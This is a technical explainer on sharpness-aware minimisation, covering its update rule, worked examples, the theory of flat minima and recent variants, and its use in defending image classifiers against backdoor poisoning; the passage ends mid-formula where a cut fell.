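# Sharpness-aware minimisation: its effect on learned features, robustness and backdoors in neural networks

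## Loss surfaces, learned features and backdoors

Ordinary training of a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce errors on the training examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights that still give few errors after a small change in the direction that increases errors most. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM to raise accuracy on new data. Later work found that it also changes what a network learns from its training data, and some researchers now use it against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network.

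Much of this research uses small image classifiers, often with the CIFAR-10 dataset. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplane, cat and truck. The training set has 50,000 images (5,000 per class) and the test set has 10,000.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is its answer. The probabilities also depend on the classifier's weights. A large network has millions of weights, and training means finding good values for them.

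The loss puts a number on "good". For a single image it is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability: about 0.1 if the network gives the right label 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives it 10%. The training loss is the average over all n training images,

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ, yᵢ),

where w stands for all the weights as one long vector, xᵢ for an image and yᵢ for its label. Low loss on the training images is only a stand-in for the real aim, which is low loss on images outside the training set. How well a network does on those is its generalisation.

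The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore steps the other way. Computing the exact gradient would take a pass over all 50,000 images for every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, the mini-batch B:

w ← w − η · (1/|B|) Σ ∇ℓ(w, xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the images in B.

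The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Mini-batches typically hold 32 to 512 examples (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*). With 250 images per batch, one pass over CIFAR-10 (an epoch) takes 200 steps. SAM keeps this loop but computes the gradient at a nearby point of higher loss instead of at the current weights.

If a network had only two weights, its training loss could be drawn as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. SGD moves downhill on this landscape until it settles near a minimum, the bottom of a valley. Real loss surfaces have millions of dimensions and many minima. Foret and colleagues start from the observation that several minima can have nearly the same training loss but perform quite differently on new data. Since training loss alone cannot distinguish these minima, researchers looked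 for a better guide in the shape of the surface around them.

### Curvature and sharpness

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the local shape depends on second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives, with one row and one column per weight. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the matching eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. Moving a short distance r along an eigenvector raises the loss by roughly ½λr², so the loss rises fastest in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max.

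Sharpness measures the same thing without derivatives. It is the most the training loss can rise when the weights move by at most a distance ρ:

sharpness = max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all weight changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Here ‖ε‖ is the Euclidean norm of the change across all the weights, and ρ is the perturbation radius. At a minimum, and for small ρ, the sharpness is about ½λ_max ρ². With ρ = 0.05, it is about 0.125 for a minimum with λ_max = 100 and 0.005 for one with λ_max = 4. Away from a minimum, the gradient adds about ρ times its norm, so high sharpness during training doesn't necessarily mean strong curvature.

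This measures the worst case, which can be rare. Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss around sharp minima and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, perhaps 5% of the dimensions, and was fairly flat in most other directions. A random change to the weights there might barely affect the loss, while a well-chosen change of the same length raises it a lot.

Papers also differ in how they measure sharpness. Keskar and colleagues found the maximum loss within a box around the trained weights, whose sides grow with the size of each weight, and divided the rise in loss by one plus the loss at the trained weights. Others report λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. Sharpness figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same measure.

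### History: flat minima before SAM

The idea of seeking flat minima long predates SAM. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed an algorithm that searches for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Their longer paper, *Flat Minima* (1997), explains that many weights in such a region can be approximate, because small changes to them barely affect the error. They therefore take fewer bits to describe than the weights in a sharp minimum, which need high precision. By the minimum description length principle, a network with a shorter description should overfit less.

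Keskar and colleagues revived the question in 2016 by training six networks with mini-batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. The large batches led to minima that were one to two orders of magnitude sharper, and to lower test accuracy on all six networks. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness score rose from about 9 to 925 and test accuracy fell from 89.2% to 87.3%. This correlation across two ways of training does not establish that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy. Dinh and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that most notions of flatness cannot be applied directly to explain generalisation in deep networks.

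### Activations, features and probes

A network turns an image's pixels into an answer through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (counted here as one of the weights) and applies a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common function, the ReLU, turns negative values into zero, so a neuron may be inactive for one image and strongly active for another.

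A feature is a pattern in the input that the activations represent. Some papers, such as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023), use the word for the activation values themselves. An image usually contains several features, any of which would be enough for the task. In an example from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024), a cat can be recognised by its fur, eyes or tail. If a network classifies every training image correctly from fur alone, training does little to make it learn about tails.

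This matters when the features no longer predict the same label. The Waterbirds dataset, which Springer and colleagues use, contains images of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. In the training images the type of bird and the background nearly always match, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background. It then misclassifies a duck in a forest. Measuring accuracy on test images with the same bias would not reveal this problem.

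Researchers use linear probes to find out which features a network has learned. They freeze the trained network, run images through it and record the activations h at some layer. They then train a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the feature of interest from h, for instance whether the background is water. Low error on held-out images means that the layer represents the feature in a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading without altering the network. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, their probes for the image class had an error of 99% on the raw pixels and 31% after the last block of layers. The later layers cannot hold more information about the image than the pixels do, but they make the class easier for a linear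 classifier to predict.

If bird type and background were correlated in the images used to train a probe for bird type, the probe could score well by detecting the background. Springer and colleagues therefore train and test their probes on balanced sets in which every combination is equally common. Even then, a good probe score only shows that the feature is available in the activations, and the network's final layer may ignore it.

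### How a backdoor gets into a network

Suppose that before anyone trains on CIFAR-10, an attacker picks 2,500 of its 50,000 training images at random, stamps a small bright patch in the corner of each and changes their labels to "airplane". The patch is the trigger, "airplane" is the target label, and the 2,500 altered images are poisoned samples. The poisoning ratio is 5%, the standard setting in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024).

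About 250 of the chosen images will already have been airplanes, so the airplane class grows from 5,000 images to about 7,250, and roughly a third of its images carry the patch. The rule "patch means airplane" holds for every patched image, so learning it lowers the training loss. The network learns this rule alongside the ordinary features for the other 47,500 images. After training, it classifies normal images as well as any other network would, but it classifies a cat with a patch as an airplane.

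Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this kind of attack in *BadNets*. In one experiment, they poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The poisoned detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned one, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

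Gu and colleagues then found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Later papers call such units backdoor neurons and identify them by their trigger-activated change, which is the average shift in a neuron's activation when the trigger is added to clean images.

In this sense, a trigger is another feature that the network learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites a result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features without some assumption about the attack, such as that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Any training method that changes which features a network learns, or how strongly it learns them, may therefore also change its backdoors.

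The patch attack is called BadNets, after the paper. The Blended attack mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct and alter only images already in the target class, which makes them harder for a person to spot. In other attacks, the attacker controls the training process as well as the data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements 20 attacks and 32 defences in one code base, and many later experiments take their settings from it.

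### Measuring attacks and defences

The clean accuracy of a backdoored network is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images for which it gives the output the attacker wants. In the CIFAR-10 case, the ASR can be measured by stamping the patch on the 9,000 test images that are not airplanes and counting how many the network classifies as airplanes. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report a clean accuracy of 91.8% and an ASR of 93.8% for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. For Blended, at a poisoning ratio of 10%, the figures were 93.4% and 97.7%. A defence should bring the ASR close to zero without reducing clean accuracy. Either goal is easy to meet alone. For example, a network that classifies every image as a cat has an ASR of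 zero.

Another pair of rates measures how well a detector finds poisoned samples. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Clean samples far outnumber poisoned ones, so even a low false positive rate can mean losing many clean samples. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 2,375 of the 2,500 poisoned images and also 2,375 of the 47,500 clean ones, so half of the images it removes would be clean. The 125 poisoned images that it misses would make up about 0.3% of the remaining data, and Zhang and colleagues still count ratios between 0.1% and 1% as attacks, though weak ones. Some papers instead give the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises the trade-off between the two rates over all possible thresholds. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection,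 and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Two kinds of defender

A defender's options depend on what they have access to. Wu and colleagues group defences by stage, from before training to when the model is used. For SAM, two defender positions matter most.

A defender may hold the suspect training data. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the defender also has a few clean samples for reference but does not know the trigger or the poisoning ratio. Such a defender can train any network on the data, including one used only to expose the poisoned samples and then discarded. They then train the final network on the filtered data. NIST notes that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, and less well against stealthy attacks.

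The defender may instead have a finished model, perhaps downloaded from a public repository, and never see its training data. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiments, this defender has the model's weights and a clean dataset 5% the size of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender tries to remove the backdoor without damaging the model, or at least to find out whether there is one. Retraining from scratch on so few images would reduce accuracy far too much.

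Zhang and colleagues use SAM to train a disposable network on the poisoned data, aiming to strengthen the backdoor so that the poisoned samples stand out. Zhu and colleagues use SAM with only clean data to weaken the backdoor in a network they intend to keep.

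## How each update is computed

SGD lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM lowers the highest loss that any weight change of length ρ or less can produce. Its objective, from Foret and colleagues, therefore has a maximisation inside the minimisation:

min over w of [ max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ ] + c‖w‖².

The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and c sets its strength. The inner maximum equals the ordinary loss L(w) plus the sharpness at w, so it is small only where both are small.

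A theorem in the same paper motivates this choice. With high probability, the loss on new data is at most the inner maximum plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². The proof assumes that random noise in the weights does not lower the loss on new data. For large networks the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, so the case for SAM rests on experiments. For any realistic trained network with ten million weights, 50,000 training images and ρ = 0.05, the extra term alone is far above 1, the highest possible error rate.

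### Two gradient passes

An exact search for the worst ε would have to cover millions of dimensions at every step. SAM instead treats the loss near w as a straight slope. With g = ∇L(w), the first-order expansion is

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·g.

The dot product ε·g is largest when ε points in the same direction as g and has the full length ρ, so

ε = ρ g/‖g‖.

One update on a mini-batch then takes four steps:

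1. Run the batch through the network at the current weights w, and compute g with a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the layers to find the slope for every weight.
2. Move to the ascent point, w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Run the same batch through the network there, and compute the new gradient g′ with another backward pass.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary step with the new gradient: w ← w − ηg′.

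Forward and backward passes make up nearly all the computation in training, so a SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an SGD step. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can use g′ in the same way.

Step 3 treats ε as a constant, although it depends on w through g. The exact gradient of L(w + ε) also has a term containing the Hessian, which Foret and colleagues drop to save computation. The largest part of this term cancels, and the rest is proportional to ρ²/‖g‖, so it matters mainly late in training, when gradients are small. This fits their test of a WideResNet (a wide version of the ResNet image classifier) on CIFAR-10, where the updates with and without the term were almost parallel in the first half of training and diverged near convergence. Dropping the term also gave a lower test error, which they could not explain.

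### A worked example

Take a loss with two weights, L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²). Its curvature is 10 along w₁ and 1 along w₂, and its gradient is (10w₁, w₂). Suppose training is at the point (1, 1), with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient norm there is √101, or about 10.05.

| Quantity | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g at the current weights | 10 | 1 |
| Perturbation ε | 0.0995 | 0.00995 |
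| Ascent point | 1.0995 | 1.00995 |
| Gradient g′ at the ascent point | 10.995 | 1.010 |
| Weights after an SGD step | 0.500 | 0.9500 |
| Weights after a SAM step | 0.450 | 0.9495 |

SAM moves w₁ to 0.45 instead of 0.50, while w₂ hardly differs. The reason is that the gradient changes fastest where the curvature is high. Moving by ε changes the gradient by about Hε, where H is the Hessian. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, this multiplies the gradient by

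1 + ρλ/‖g‖.

Here the factor is 1.0995 for w₁ and 1.00995 for w₂. Both factors grow as training approaches a minimum and ‖g‖ shrinks. At (0.1, 0.1) they are about 2.0 and 1.1, so SAM nearly doubles the step in the steep direction.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, use the direction of the worst nearby point to explain why a gradient computed at one point is applied at another. They prove that, for a loss with positive curvature in every direction, a sufficiently long move along g′ raises the loss more than an equally long move along g. A step against g′ therefore leads more directly away from the high-loss region. The worked example shows the effect even at a distance of 0.1. On the circle of that radius, the loss is highest in a direction whose w₂ component is 0.0918 times its w₁ component. This ratio is 0.0919 for g′ and 0.1 for g.

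### The gradient-norm approximation

Substituting ε = ρg/‖g‖ into the expansion of the loss, and keeping one more term, gives

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖ + ½εᵀHε.

To first order in ρ, SAM therefore minimises ℓ + ρ‖∇ℓ‖, the loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. The gradient of this penalty is ρHg/‖g‖, which is the correction Hε to the update in the worked example.

A penalty on the gradient favours flat regions indirectly, because at a given distance from a minimum the gradient is larger in directions of higher curvature. But a steep slope far from any minimum also incurs the penalty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* that the gradient term dominates for most of training and that the curvature term becomes comparable only late, when gradients are small. In the worked example, moving from (1, 1) to the ascent point raises the loss by 1.055,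 of which the curvature term contributes 0.050, or about 5%. Starting from (0.01, 0.01), it contributes about 83% of the increase.

### Radius, normalisation and batch size

The radius ρ controls how much SAM differs from SGD. Foret and colleagues tried six values from 0.01 to 0.5 and recommend 0.05 as a default, though some of their networks did best with 0.1 or 0.2 on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. A larger radius guards against larger weight changes, but the straight-slope approximation is less accurate over the longer distance. The direction of the perturbation also matters. In their CIFAR-10 test, perturbations along the gradient gave higher accuracy than random ones of fixed length.

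Because ρ is the length of the whole perturbation, its effect on each weight depends on how many weights there are. Pruning makes a network smaller by setting unimportant weights to zero. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that if ρ stays fixed, the average absolute perturbation over the original weights shrinks as pruning proceeds. They multiply ρ by 1/√(1 − s), where s is the share of weights removed, so ρ is about 3.2 times as large when 90% of the weights are pruned. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, try to make the choice of ρ less critical by adding a prediction step before the perturbation. On a two-variable test function, the resulting paths scattered less than SAM's as ρ varied.

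Dividing by ‖g‖ gives every perturbation the same length. Some theoretical work omits this normalisation and uses ε = ρg, which is easier to analyse. *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Dai, Ahn and Sra, 2023) shows that the omission changes the method in two ways.

Removing the normalisation makes training less stable. On a quadratic loss with largest curvature λ, ordinary gradient descent converges if the learning rate is below 2/λ. Below that limit, normalised SAM does not diverge, whatever the value of ρ. Without normalisation, the limit falls to 2/(λ + ρλ²). In the worked example, where λ = 10, this lowers the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 at ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 1 the limit is 0.018, so the example's learning rate of 0.05 would make training diverge. Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern early in the training of two small networks on CIFAR-10.

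Omitting normalisation also changes SAM's behaviour near a minimum. As the gradient approaches zero, so does ρg, and the method becomes ordinary gradient descent. The normalised perturbation keeps its length, which prevents the weights from settling exactly at the minimum. If w₂ is already zero in the worked example, SAM eventually alternates between w₁ = 0.033 and w₁ = −0.033. Large networks often have connected sets of minima instead of a single point, and this continued movement lets SAM drift along them towards flatter regions. In a toy model whose minima form two lines, Dai and colleagues prove that SAM drifts to the point where the lines cross, while the un-normalised version stops before reaching it. The effect on accuracy is less clear, as they note that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found similar performance with and without normalisation for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

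The number of examples used to compute ε affects how well the network generalises. The objective defines the worst weight change for the whole training set, but in practice each mini-batch has its own. In their CIFAR experiments, Foret and colleagues divided each batch of 256 images among eight processors, computed a separate perturbation for each group of 32, and averaged the resulting gradients. They call the group size m. With a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, smaller values of m tended to give better accuracy on new data. Sharpness measured with small m also predicted the gap between training and test performance better than sharpness measured over the whole training set.

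Computing ε on a small group of examples changes the objective, because SAM then uses the weight change that is worst for each group separately. It also makes ε noisier, and this noise may be useful. Wang and colleagues describe a variant, Friendly SAM, that subtracts a running estimate of the full gradient from the mini-batch gradient and perturbs the weights along what remains. In their tests on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, it reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for SAM.

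### Adaptive SAM

SAM measures every weight change on the same scale, whether the weight is 0.01 or 10. This is a problem in networks with ReLU neurons, where multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 can change the sharpness a great deal without changing the network's output. This was part of Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness as an explanation of generalisation.

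Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, solve this by allowing larger weights to move further. Let T be a diagonal matrix with the absolute values of the weights, |w₁|, |w₂| and so on, along its diagonal. Adaptive SAM replaces the constraint ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, which limits changes relative to the size of each weight. The same first-order argument then gives

ε = ρ T²g/‖Tg‖.

In practice, a small constant added to the diagonal keeps the calculation stable for weights near zero.

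Suppose two weights, one before a ReLU neuron and one after it, are both 1, and the gradient is (1, 1). With ρ = 0.1, SAM and adaptive SAM both change each weight by 7%. Rescaling the weights to 3 and 1/3 leaves the output the same but changes the gradient to (1/3, 3). SAM then changes the larger weight by 0.4% and the smaller one by 30%, while adaptive SAM still changes each by 7%.

Across networks trained with different settings, Kwon and colleagues found that the adaptive sharpness measure had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the gap between training and test performance, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary measure. But this better correlation has not led to a consistent advantage in accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adaptive SAM beat SAM by 0.5 percentage points with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but the two differed by about 0.1 points or less on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million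 photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhu and colleagues use the adaptive version in their backdoor defence.

A few months before SAM, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced a nearly identical method, which also perturbs the weights to raise the loss and trains with the gradient at the perturbed weights. It was designed for adversarial training, in which the training images contain small changes chosen to cause errors. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small weight perturbations improved robustness to such changes, while large ones reduced it.

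### The original gains in accuracy

Foret and colleagues accounted for SAM's extra computation by also training the SGD networks for twice as many epochs and reporting the better of the two results. In a 200-epoch comparison with basic data augmentation, SAM reduced a WideResNet's test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. The gains were smaller for some networks that already had strong regularisation. The test error of the best CIFAR-100 model without pretraining fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

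On ImageNet, SAM's benefit depended on the length of training. Training with SAM for 100 epochs takes about as much computation as training with SGD for 200. With that much computation, ResNet-50 had an error of 22.5% with SAM and 22.3% with SGD. With twice as much, SAM's error fell to 21.4% while SGD's stayed at 22.3%. After 400 epochs, SAM's error was 20.9%. For the deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, SGD's error rose between 200 and 400 epochs, a sign of overfitting, whereas SAM's continued to fall slightly.

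### Changes proposed in 2026

Many variants have followed, and three from 2026 each change a different part of the update.

Chen and Zhou try to approximate the inner maximum more accurately. Taking several ascent steps instead of one has brought little benefit. Foret and colleagues found the same 2.77% test error on CIFAR-10 with one step and with five, and a small improvement on CIFAR-100. Chen and Zhou attribute this to the path, which may curve over several steps, so that the gradient at its end may no longer point from the original weights towards the worst point. Their method, XSAM, searches for that direction by measuring the loss at 20 to 40 points on an arc in the plane containing both the move to the ascent point and the gradient there. It then steps away from the point with the highest loss. The best angle changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough.

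Wang and colleagues' method, LE-SAM, fixes the rise in loss instead of the radius. It chooses a target rise σ and sets the radius to σ/‖g‖, so that the first-order estimate of the rise is always σ. Smaller gradients therefore lead to larger perturbations, up to a cap on the radius that prevents extreme ones. σ falls to zero towards the end of training. LE-SAM holds ε constant when computing the gradient, as SAM does, so each step is still a SAM step with a different radius. To first order, it minimises L + σ log‖∇L‖, which means the gradient norm is still part of the objective, but in logarithmic form. The update therefore supports a weaker conclusion than that of Wang and colleagues, who argue that a constant first-order term has no gradient and so leaves curvature as the main training signal.

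The third change is to avoid the extra backward pass. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, keep a running average of the weights, w̄, and replace the gradient direction with the direction from this average to the current weights:

ε = ρ(w − w̄)/‖w − w̄‖.

Each step computes the gradient at w̄ + ε, uses it to update w, and then updates the average w̄. The direction of the perturbation ε comes from weights already in memory, so each step needs only one backward pass. The averaged weights serve as the final model.

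The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Each row comes from a separate paper with its own training settings, so only figures within a row are directly comparable.

| Method | Backward passes per step | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: SGD | SAM | New method | ImageNet, ResNet-50: SAM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSAM (Chen and Zhou) | 2 | 78.55 | 80.93 | 81.24 | 77.04 | 77.22 |
| LE-SAM (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | 78.31 | 80.17 | 81.51 | 76.70 | 77.41 |
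| EMASAM (Ratchatorn and Tanaka) | 1 | 77.62 | 79.80 | 79.87 | 76.71 | 76.87 |

XSAM's gains are small, but it adds almost no training time to SAM. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs took 2.43 hours instead of 2.40. Chen and Zhou also tuned SAM's learning rate, weight decay and radius first, so they compared XSAM with a well-tuned baseline. LE-SAM shows the largest improvement over SAM and needs only a few extra calculations per step. But its SAM baseline on CIFAR-100 is 0.76 points below Chen and Zhou's, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, LE-SAM's advantage with ResNet-18 was 0.08 points, less than the variation between runs.

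EMASAM roughly matches SAM in the table with half the backward passes, although Ratchatorn and Tanaka do not report training times. Its results vary more between networks. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, EMASAM reached 82.3% and SAM 79.4%, but averaging the weights without any perturbation gave 81.5%, so most of the advantage came from the averaging. The comparison also favours EMASAM, because its 82.3% was the best result from a search over nine radii on the same network and dataset, while SAM used its default of 0.05. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, EMASAM reached 83.0% and SAM 84.1%. The methods also used different momentum settings, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the perturbation.

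A simpler way to save computation is to choose SAM or SGD at random at each step, with equal probability, which needs 1.5 backward passes per step on average. In Ratchatorn and Tanaka's ImageNet test with ResNet-50, this gave 76.64% accuracy, compared with 76.71% for SAM. Another simple method is to start with SGD and switch to SAM late in training. When Wang and colleagues switched only after epoch 160, ResNet-18 did almost as well on CIFAR-100 as with SAM throughout.

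## What changes in the loss surface, and whether it explains better accuracy

Training with SAM usually ends at a flatter minimum than training with SGD. A loss with only two weights is enough to show how this happens:

L = ½(xy − 1)².

Here x and y are the weights of a tiny two-layer network that multiplies its input first by x and then by y. Its only training example has input 1 and target 1, so every pair of weights with xy = 1 has zero loss. Where both weights are positive, these minima form a curve through (4, 0.25), (1, 1) and (0.25, 4), which is the floor of a long, bent valley.

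At any minimum, the Hessian has rows (y², 1) and (1, x²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and x² + y². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the valley floor, where the loss stays at zero. The other eigenvalue is the curvature across the valley, which is about 16 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1), the flattest point on the curve.

### Why SAM drifts along the valley

The gradient of this loss is (xy − 1) times the vector (y, x), so it points across the valley and is zero on the floor. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02, starting slightly up one side at (4, 0.26), goes down to about (3.999, 0.250) and stays there.

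SAM with ρ = 0.1 takes its gradient from a point further up the side of the loss valley than the current weights. The slope there is steep even when the weights are almost at the bottom, so the step overshoots and lands on the other side. The next step overshoots in the opposite direction.

| | Start | Ascent point | Gradient at the ascent point | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | (4.0000, 0.2600) | (4.0065, 0.3598) | (0.159, 1.769) | (3.9968, 0.2246) |
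| Second step | (3.9968, 0.2246) | (3.9912, 0.1248) | (−0.063, −2.003) | (3.9981, 0.2647) |

The two moves nearly cancel in y but not in x. The first lowers x by 0.0032, and the second raises it by only 0.0013. These amounts differ because the x part of the gradient is proportional to y, which is 0.36 at the first ascent point and 0.12 at the second. Each pair of steps brings x about 0.002 closer to 1.

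Once the bouncing is regular, each step shrinks x² − y² by a fraction of about 8ηρ²/(2 − ηλ)², where λ = x² + y². At (4, 0.25), that fraction is 0.06%. By this formula, SAM needs about 1,400 steps to reduce the curvature from 16 to 8, and nearly 12,000 to bring both weights within 0.03 of 1. The drift ends at (1, 1), where x² − y² is zero.

*Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) plots the paths of three methods on (xy − 1)², which is twice this loss. SAM travels along the line of minima towards (1, 1). Gradient descent and SAM without normalisation both stop at a minimum close to where they first reach the line.

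Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove that both the bouncing and the drift occur much more generally. They start with a quadratic loss that curves upwards in every direction and has a single direction of greatest curvature. If the learning rate is below 1/(2λ_max), SAM almost always ends up alternating between two points on either side of the minimum. Both lie along the direction of greatest curvature, at a distance of

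ηρλ_max/(2 − ηλ_max)

from the minimum. With the curvature at (4, 0.25), this distance is 0.019. The alternation does not solve the min-max problem from which SAM is derived, since the solution for a quadratic is the minimum itself.

On a quadratic the curvature is the same everywhere, so no point is flatter than another. Bartlett and colleagues then let the curvature vary and calculate SAM's next update from one of the two bouncing points. Most of the update is the jump to the other point. The rest, apart from small error terms, is a step of roughly ½ηρ² times the gradient of λ_max, in the direction that lowers λ_max. SAM is in effect running a second, much slower gradient descent on the curvature, with a learning rate of about 0.0001 in the example, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary descent. Computing the gradient of λ_max directly would require third derivatives of the loss, but SAM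 gets this effect from two ordinary gradients.

Gradient descent can bounce too, but only where the curvature reaches about 2/η, which is 100 in the example. SAM bounces at any curvature.

The drift can also raise the loss. In one simulation, Bartlett and colleagues used a loss with its minimum at the origin and gentler curvature further out. From the same starting point, gradient descent went straight to the minimum, while SAM with a large radius of 1 bounced away towards flatter regions with higher loss.

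### Which curvature SAM reduces

The two-weight example has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so λ_max and total curvature are the same measure of flatness. A real network has many non-zero eigenvalues, and one minimum can have a lower λ_max than another but a higher total curvature. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, work out which of these quantities SAM reduces.

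The loss at a distance ρ from the weights can be defined in the worst direction, in the direction of the gradient, or as an average over random directions. For small ρ, minimising each of these losses exactly would favour a different kind of minimum.

| Direction of the weight change | Quantity that is lowest at the preferred minimum | Version of SAM with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Largest eigenvalue, λ_max | Full training set at every step |
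| Gradient | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | None |
| Random, averaged | Trace (the sum of all eigenvalues) | One example at every step |

The middle row is surprising. SAM replaces the worst direction with the gradient direction, and exactly minimising the resulting loss would reduce the wrong eigenvalue. But SAM makes a second approximation by dropping the Hessian term from its gradient. Under this simplified update, the bouncing turns the gradient towards the direction of greatest curvature, so the gradient nearly aligns with the worst direction. Full-batch SAM therefore reduces λ_max as intended, although considering either approximation alone would be misleading.

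With one example per step, the same mechanism reduces the trace. Once the network fits an example exactly, the Hessian of that example's loss has a single non-zero eigenvalue. SAM reduces this eigenvalue for each example in turn, and the average of these eigenvalues over the training set is the trace of the full Hessian.

Suppose one minimum has eigenvalues 10, 1 and 1, and another has 8, 7 and 6. Full-batch SAM would favour the second, because its largest eigenvalue is smaller (8 versus 10). Per-example SAM would favour the first, because its trace is smaller (12 versus 21).

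These theorems assume a connected set of minima, a very small learning rate and radius, and training for on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps. They also do not cover the usual case, in which SAM computes its perturbation on a batch of perhaps 32 or 128 examples. The examples in a batch can have different directions of greatest curvature, and then the gradients cannot line up with all of them. Wen and colleagues give a two-example loss where this happens and leave intermediate batch sizes as an open problem.

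### Flatter minima late in training

If SAM's main effect is to move the weights along a valley floor, it should matter most after training has reached the floor. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by switching between SGD and SAM partway through training. The experiments used several standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ρ = 0.05, and kept the initial weights, mini-batch order and other settings the same.

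For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout. Adding any SAM at the end also sharply reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. By contrast, networks trained with SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest were clearly sharper and less accurate than those trained with SAM throughout.

Zhou and colleagues explain the speed of the change by stability. An optimiser can stay at a minimum only if small deviations from it do not grow, and SAM is harder to satisfy than SGD. Their bounds are

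SGD: S ≤ B/(η²γ)

SAM: S(1 + ρ²γS/B) ≤ B/(η²γ)

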